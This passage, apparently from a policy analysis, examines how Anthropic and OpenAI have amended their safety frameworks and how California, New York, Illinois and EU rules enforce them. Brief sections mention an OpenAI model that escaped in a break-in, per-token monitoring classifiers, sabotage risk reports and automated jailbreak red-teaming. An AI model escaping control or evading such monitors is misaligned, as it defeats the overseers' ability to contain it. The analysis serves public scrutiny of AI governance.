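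In October 2024 Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describe the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's measures keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This sounds firmer than the original because it drops the word "implicitly". But the October rewrite had also replaced many specific safeguards with general descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve, so more now depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own work.

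The same rewrite replaced an automatic requirement with a decision to be made later. Originally, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. From version 2.0, Anthropic would respond to this ability only by testing the model further and preparing the safeguards faster. Anthropic said it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen called for ASL-3 safeguards.

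Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no pledge to pause. It divides safeguards into those the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and those it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to require security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves for its future models, and now only recommends it.

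Anthropic gave a political reason for this split, in addition to its arguments about rivals and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them, which left a weak case for collective action, and the US government shifted its focus to competitiveness. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

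*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that if the recommendations describe what would keep the industry safe, a developer that does less is doing too little by its own account. The post cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought that if Anthropic fell short of its own recommendations while in the lead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance would largely have failed. Anthropic can accept the first point and still defend the split, since it argues that holding back alone would not make up for others' failures. But the change alters what outsiders can demand. Under the old policy, releasing a model with inadequate safeguards would have been a breach, whereas now the company discloses the gap in a Risk Report and can proceed.

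Williams and Freund worry more that the many developers who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may copy its retreat from pausing but not the Risk Reports that were supposed to compensate for it.

In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The clarification created no duty, since the company was already free to pause, but it counters any argument within the company that the policy lists every case for a pause. Anthropic used this freedom in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing that decision, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That statement, made in parentheses, is about as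 close as the company now comes to its old pledge, and it depends entirely on what the company believes.

### Changes made shortly before a promise fell due

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025, it wrote in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" this kind of commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

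Anthropic had kept part of the promise in substance. Version 2.1 named several abilities that would need more than ASL-3 protection, including substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. But Anthropic never fully worked out what that protection would be. Under its current policy, the company uses safety levels only to describe the safeguards it already has.

Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, also shortly before it activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees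 could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

Anthropic's old policy required it to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This document would identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one and ended the duty to write the case.

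Karnofsky had been pushing for a new version of Anthropic's policy for a year, so the company did not rewrite the whole policy to escape this one duty. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Its August Risk Report has a long section on the same risk, with an argument in eight numbered claims. Anthropic has continued much of the work without being bound to do it in that form. If it stopped arguing the case so fully, critics would now find it harder to call that a breach.

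Anthropic has also changed rules that it had failed to follow. In October 2024 it admitted four lapses from its original policy. It had run some tests late, and it responded partly by lengthening the interval between rounds. It had updated a set of tasks without first amending the policy, which the policy could be read as requiring, so it removed the ambiguity. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in effective compute, and it replaced that margin with a more general requirement. The fourth lapse, the omission of some basic testing techniques, was the only one for which the remedy was simply to follow the rule better. Anthropic said that nobody could yet estimate the safety margin with confidence, which is a good reason to change that rule, but a company that amends the rules it fails to follow will always have a fairly clean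 record under the current version.

A notice period would make it harder for a developer to weaken a commitment before the review. If any weaker rule had taken effect only 90 days after publication, the promise to define ASL-4 would have remained in force until 29 June 2025, and Anthropic would have had to keep it or openly break it when it activated ASL-3. Any model that crossed the old research threshold before 25 May 2026 would have needed an affirmative case. The company could still have changed its policy, but not in time to affect a decision less than 90 days away.

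Stricter rules would not need the wait, and it would be unfortunate to delay a change like version 3.2, which gave the Trust more power. But someone has to decide whether a change makes a rule weaker or stricter, and people can disagree. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross its threshold for automated AI research by speeding up research if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is weak evidence of that. A critic could reasonably call this change a loosening.

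If the new wording was looser, it did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, the company wrote that it might meet the definition imminently, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). By 10 November it had determined that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the second amendment as basing this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model itself met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

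Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so the company can meet the threshold before any of its models does. The practical effect is less clear, because outsiders must review a heavily redacted Risk Report only when it covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was meanwhile considering another amendment, which Infobae describes as a way to keep humans in charge of developing its frontier models. This amendment would probably make the policy stricter.

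### Promises that depend on competitors

A competitor clause can change what a developer has to do without any amendment to the framework. Anthropic's current clauses are in an appendix that it added in version 3.0, and OpenAI's clause is in its April 2025 framework.

| Clause | Condition | Evidence needed | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | It must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
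| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make strong safety arguments | "Strong evidence" about all of them | It must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can | Relies on its own best efforts to assess them |
| Anthropic, when a competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" that the competitor uses it | It must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |
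| OpenAI, when a competitor is careless | A competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires | No meaningful rise in overall risk; a public announcement; safeguards still stronger than the competitor's |

OpenAI's clause lets it become less careful, while Anthropic's clauses can only make it more careful. Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. Its original policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception considerably, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to put significant effort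 into persuading the American government to regulate the risk.

Anthropic therefore had an escape clause for as long as it had the pause pledge, and Williams and Freund think many readers never realised this. They also point out that under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful.

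The starting point matters because Anthropic will often lack evidence about its rivals. Without that evidence, the new policy leaves the company with weaker safeguards than the old one would have.

Anthropic's two promises to delay also leave a large gap. If Anthropic and four competitors were all about to build a highly capable model, and one competitor was careless, neither promise would apply. The first requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the second requires all its competitors to be careful. Anthropic might still decide to wait, but it has not promised to. This looks much like the actual situation, given Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

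A developer can also change the conditions indirectly. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. When it reworded that threshold in April and July 2026, it changed when these clauses would require it to delay for safety, even though the wording of the promises stayed the same.

A different danger with OpenAI's clause is that several developers could weaken their safeguards in response to one careless rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at nine and another developer with a similar clause at eight. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at three, both companies could drop to four and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, and it may work while only one company invokes its clause. If several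 do, each can truthfully say that its own change adds little risk, even if the changes together add a lot.

The public announcement is probably the most useful of OpenAI's limits, because it lets others dispute the comparison before a third company relies on it. OpenAI also commits to sharing information that supports its claim to be safer than the rival, but nobody outside the company has to agree with that claim.

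### OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the text dated from December 2023, despite the revision of April 2025, and that OpenAI said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. The decision followed the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might have Critical cyber ability.

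OpenAI gave more warning than Anthropic's amendment clause would require, because it announced the rewrite of its framework before it had a new text. But announcing it early meant that, until the replacement was ready, OpenAI had to judge Astra under a framework it had publicly called out of date, or under rules it announced in the meantime.

OpenAI did announce some strict measures. It made a new form of monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had also applied it since 7 August whenever Astra used tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because,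 according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI accepted the substantial burden of a fifth more computing within weeks of the break-in. A framework that was hard to amend might have delayed that decision. This is a good reason to let companies tighten their rules quickly, but it doesn't justify letting them loosen the rules just as fast.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the replacement. It described the safeguards for Astra in a September post and its new stage reviews in a November post. OpenAI's promises are therefore spread across the framework and several later announcements. OpenAI could withdraw a practice described only in a post without amending the framework.

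### Promises to write a rule later

Anthropic puts unfinished plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced with version 3.0 of its framework. The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, many of them with dates. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It can change them, but says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it could not achieve it. It must report changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports.

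Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the old wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One archived goal, set in February 2026, was to have an internal method of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) by 1 January 2027. The method had to find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons questions at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

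Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of bug bounties the company ran between 20 April and 11 September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a fairly clear test, and anyone can still read the original wording. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, so outsiders can more easily check what the goal was than whether the company met it.

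Other goals were less demanding. In April Anthropic reported that it had achieved its goal of launching "moonshot" research projects on security. A company can launch such projects without improving its security. To its credit, Anthropic replaced this goal with more detailed ones for the projects. It had also completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

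A Roadmap goal can be a promise to write a rule. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic set a goal of producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company reasoned that policies designed to stop the deployment of dangerous models may not be enough unless something also governs the speed of research. This worry is sensible because each model in a series could pass its own review while the company moved too fast to learn from any of them.

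The framework may turn out to be advice to governments. The Roadmap's first goals included a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed laws that become stricter as risks grow. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei announced the six-week delay, which Anthropic undertook alone. Anthropic's intentions had either changed or been more flexible than the prospectus suggested.

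The date falls in the same month that Anthropic decides whether to begin pretraining its next model. If the company finishes the framework on time and applies it to itself, the framework could provide the standard that the decision now lacks. If the company finishes late, it will have to report a missed goal, but it may already have started the training run by then.

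## Which laws require developers to follow their own frameworks?

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own published framework may be breaking California law. New York will have a similar law from January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly independent audit from 2028. These laws can make developers follow their frameworks, but they don't set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to doing so, but companies can decline to sign it.

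### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy (*California SB 53*, 2025), a developer of that size must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to comply is the most important part, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, partly because developers would face financial penalties for breaking their commitments.

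California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has a much higher threshold, so a framework that used only that definition could leave out dangers that the law covers.

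A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. The subject most relevant to deferred decisions is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer's framework must therefore cover the release review. But the developer chooses its own thresholds, and it could describe a review that leaves the final decision entirely to the chief executive's discretion.

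When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. It doesn't have to explain why the results justified the release. For models used internally, it must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries under California's public records law.

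A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter about timing but doesn't require a justification.

The statute doesn't settle whether a developer can rely on a weakened rule before publishing the change. Suppose a developer weakens a rule on Monday, releases a model under the new rule on Tuesday, and publishes the change within the 30 days allowed. The developer could argue that it met the deadline. The state could answer that the developer must publish the framework it complies with, so the old text still applied on Tuesday.

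SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have followed their frameworks. An exception covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it does not cover failures to follow a framework. A company that honestly misread its framework and skipped a safeguard could still owe a penalty for skipping it, even if the exception excused its claim to have complied.

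The penalty depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Because large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a release without three required safeguards might count as one violation or three. Either way, the fine alone is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a profitable model, though the publicity of a state lawsuit might.

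The state also needs to find out about breaches. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The listed recipients don't include outside evaluators such as METR, so these provisions may not protect an employee who takes a concern to one of them first.

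### What the law can and can't enforce

Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that scores above 50% on a test, and another promises that its safety committee will review every model before the chief executive decides whether the benefits justify the risks. Each then releases a model that scores 60% on the test.

The first developer has broken its framework, and therefore the law. The second hasn't, as long as the committee held its review before the chief executive made the decision. If the chief executive had released the model before the committee met, the second developer would have broken the law even if the model was harmless. The Attorney General could prove this from dates and meeting minutes, without showing how dangerous the model was.

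SB 53 therefore gives a deferred decision some binding force. The developer must hold a review when any triggering event named in its framework occurs, and if the framework names the person who must approve a release, nobody else can approve it. A default such as "the model stays in research until the committee agrees" also becomes enforceable. But if the framework requires only that the company believe the benefits outweigh the risks, the law enforces no more than that. A developer can also write an escape clause into its framework and use it without a breach. For example, OpenAI's clause on careless competitors would let it lawfully lower its safeguards if the clause's conditions were met.

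This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, since precise limits are much easier to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's demands as very low. He said a developer can adopt any safety plan it likes, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

This can also help a developer that wants outsiders to trust it, because it can now write a precise limit into its framework and face a penalty for breaking it. In the earlier invented example, a combined loss of more than 0.4 from a legal penalty and damage to its reputation would have made the developer's promise to keep to a 1% limit believable. The fine under SB 53 is probably too small to do this alone, and the developer could still amend the limit before exceeding it.

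### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating a second bill to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the original text with language close to California's. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

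New York's duties to publish and follow a framework are almost the same as California's. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, including the review before release. California's SB 53 doesn't include that phrase. The phrase might help the state challenge a framework that devotes one sentence to the review, but it doesn't specify what the review must find.

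New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The New York and Illinois laws expressly deny private citizens the right to sue over violations. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the state's law doesn't expressly rule out private suits.

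New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a developer could file it correctly and still release a model that its own staff considered dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any share of the programme's costs that it owes.

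A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and could become more important than the disclosure statement. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It might use these powers to get fuller accounts of release decisions, but the act doesn't clearly authorise it to decide how much risk is acceptable.

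### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in summer 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties for large developers begin in January 2028. The firm thinks the three states' similar laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because leading developers operate in all three states.

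The main addition is the audit, which Wilson Sonsini describes as the first such requirement in the United States. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its framework duties. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it can ban copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

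The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An Illinois auditor could ask whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed a model when the framework required it to, whereas the company's embedded assessors aren't tasked with checking whether it follows its own commitments. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including how it empowers the senior people responsible. This might reveal that executives routinely ignore a safety officer who has a formal right to object. However, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act doesn't define "internal controls", so auditors may interpret this requirement differently.

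If a framework allows a developer to release a dangerous model, an auditor can still find that the developer complied perfectly. The audit may also come too late to affect the release. If a company skipped a model's review in February 2028 and the auditor reported in December, customers might have had the model for ten months by then. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

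Illinois's penalties match New York's, rising from $1 million to $3 million, and failing to have an audit is itself a violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that a developer might eventually satisfy the Illinois law by following federal rules instead. The state would first have to designate federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits.

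### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other suitable means. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's final text on an unofficial website.

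Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It may also have to keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it.

This is a standard for release, which the three American laws don't have. A signatory that finds unacceptably high risk must reduce it before deploying the model, whereas Anthropic's voluntary policy would allow it to deploy anyway. An inconclusive review also prevents release, since nobody has yet determined that the risk is acceptable.

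But the developer makes the determination itself, using criteria it wrote. For the main risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, which is a little circular because the Code gives no figure for how much risk is too much. So two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model and each have a coherent explanation.

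The Code does limit that freedom. A developer must include a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people might get around. It must describe in advance, at least broadly, which safeguards each tier will require, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A signatory couldn't omit a tier's safeguards from its EU framework entirely, as OpenAI did for its Critical thresholds, though a few general sentences might be enough.

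Signatories must also name triggers for light tests during a model's life, such as elapsed time, computing power or wider access. They carry out a full assessment before releasing the model in Europe. They repeat it when they have reason to think something, such as an accident or near miss, has seriously weakened their case for the model. For their most capable models, they generally update the assessment every six months.

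The Code has more careful rules than the American laws about who assesses risk. A company can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by, for example, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or product development. OpenAI's decision to put its safety department under a vice-president of research and safety would fit poorly with that arrangement, although the Code allows companies to divide responsibility in other ways.

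A developer must give the EU's AI Office a report by the time its model goes on sale. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, when that explanation would stop being true, and how the developer decided to proceed. The office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must supply its reasons for proceeding without delay. The report doesn't need the office's approval, so the developer can launch the model before an official has read the report.

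The European Commission can act after a model is released. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. A recall would cost a developer far more than California's maximum fine for one violation. The Commission can also reject a company's interpretation of its own standard, which no outside body can do under most frameworks. That will matter only if the Commission has enough expertise to disagree with a developer about technical evidence and is willing to do so.

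When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Once it has a model on the market, it must also assess at least every 12 months whether it has followed the framework, and list any failures and the reasons for them. The Code does not require long notice before a signatory weakens a rule, but the office can see a change much sooner than California's 30-day limit guarantees.

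| Law or code | Start date | Standard for release | Procedure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | None beyond the developer's own framework | Publish and follow the framework; summarise risk assessments at release | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | None beyond the developer's own framework | Close to California's, with a disclosure statement | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
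| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | None beyond the developer's own framework | Close to California's, with a disclosure statement and yearly audit | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Risks must be acceptable under criteria the developer writes and justifies | Full assessment before release; report to the AI Office | Commission can demand information and access, or order recalls, under the AI Act |

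### Voluntary promises and separate legal documents

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not belong in this table. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that signed the Accord but never appointed an auditor would owe no penalty under it. If the company claimed to have appointed one, however, it might violate California law, since the claim could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

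Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is in a similar position. The company calls it "our voluntary framework" and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Anthropic writes in the policy that it wants to keep the document focused on the measures and catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it will use separate documents where the law requires something more or different.

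The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also sets out the tiers Anthropic uses to evaluate its models and how it protects their weights. Anthropic says much of it builds on practices it has followed under the voluntary policy since 2023. The two documents therefore overlap but have different legal effects.

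California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Anthropic has presented its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires, so the law clearly covers it. Whether the law also covers Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is less clear. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a critic could argue that the policy fits this definition too. Anthropic could reply that a developer must comply only with the framework it publishes to meet the statute. The second reading seems more natural, but the statute has no procedure for designating one document and excluding another.

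If Anthropic is right, several of its best-known promises are not directly enforceable under SB 53 unless the compliance framework repeats them. These include the schedule for Risk Reports, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to withhold consent in some cases, and the promise to delay a highly capable model when Anthropic has a clear lead. Missing a Risk Report would break the voluntary policy, but to obtain a penalty, the Attorney General would need to find the same duty in the compliance framework or show that Anthropic had misled people about the report.

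The choice of which document serves as the legal framework also affects amendments, because California's duty to justify material changes wouldn't cover a purely voluntary policy. But Anthropic could have dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 even if the voluntary policy had been its legal framework. It would have had to publish the new text with a justification, which it did anyway.

Companies can reasonably argue for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from a legal compliance framework. If every ambitious goal could lead to a fine, a company would probably publish fewer of them, and the Responsible Scaling Policy contains experiments that Anthropic expects to revise. A narrower legal document can also use terms that a regulator can apply. But the public may judge a company by the promises in its voluntary policy, while the state can enforce only the compliance framework. Anthropic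 could reduce the confusion by marking which promises in its voluntary policy also appear in its compliance framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the case could become the law's first test.

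The Midas Project read one clause as requiring the safeguards for a model with High cyber ability, while OpenAI said the clause required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, but admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the text was unclear. He thought OpenAI was calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed the framework nor updated it before the release.

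Even on OpenAI's own reading of the clause, it had to apply the safeguards if the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the ability was absent, especially since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

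The framework did not require OpenAI to treat an ability as present whenever tests couldn't rule it out, so the state would probably have to prove that the ability was there, using tests that OpenAI itself considered incomplete. Such a requirement would have made the weakness of the tests count against the company.

Some invented odds show how these uncertainties combine. Suppose OpenAI had omitted the safeguards, a court had a 50% chance of accepting the Midas Project's reading, and, if it accepted OpenAI's reading instead, it had a 20% chance of finding long-range autonomy. The state's chance of winning would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 60%. If the clause plainly required the safeguards for every High cyber model, the state would be almost certain to win on the same facts.

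The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the ambiguity would reduce the expected penalty by at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The ambiguity probably affects the decision to sue much more. An Attorney General choosing a first case under a new law has good reason to prefer a breach that a judge can see from the text over one that requires weighing conflicting expert opinions about autonomy tests.

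If OpenAI's safety report changed the meaning of the clause, the company arguably had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but it didn't need to amend the framework if the report only explained what the clause had always meant. The more ambiguous a clause is, the more easily a developer can call a change a clarification. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, which would at least have let outsiders object before the decision was final.

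If OpenAI's reading of the clause was reasonable and sincere, the good-faith exception would probably cover its public claim to have complied. The exception wouldn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the clause required. California's legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes, but included no rule for interpreting a company's framework. Courts often resolve an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule for frameworks would give developers a strong reason to write more clearly.

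This kind of ambiguity is easier to fix than the vagueness in much of OpenAI's framework. A court could decide once whether the safeguards require both abilities, and the answer would apply to later models too. But a court reviewing OpenAI's judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk would face a new question with each model, and its earlier rulings would be little help.

The public record of the dispute contains no such ruling. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists claims under general unfair-competition and nuisance law.

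From 2028, the Illinois audit could lead to earlier answers in disputes like this one. An auditor required to report any material deviation from OpenAI's framework would have to decide what the clause meant and whether the company had followed it, even if no prosecutor brought a case.

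## Can a court enforce a promise to decide later?

Older, more general laws also apply to a developer's promises, including those in a voluntary policy that SB 53 may not cover. Someone could sue for breach of contract, for deception or as a shareholder. A promise to decide later is hard to enforce in any of these ways because it commits the company to so little. A false statement about how the company makes its decisions is much easier to sue over, and California relied partly on such statements when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

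### Who could sue for breach of contract?

American judges often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Under its general rule, a contract requires one side to make a promise and the other to give or promise something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, but it asks for nothing in return. Readers give the company nothing for the report, so they have no contract to sue on if it fails to publish one.

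A company can make a contract with the public at large. In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both, and the court made the company pay. But unlike that advertisement, a safety framework doesn't offer readers a specific reward for a specific action.

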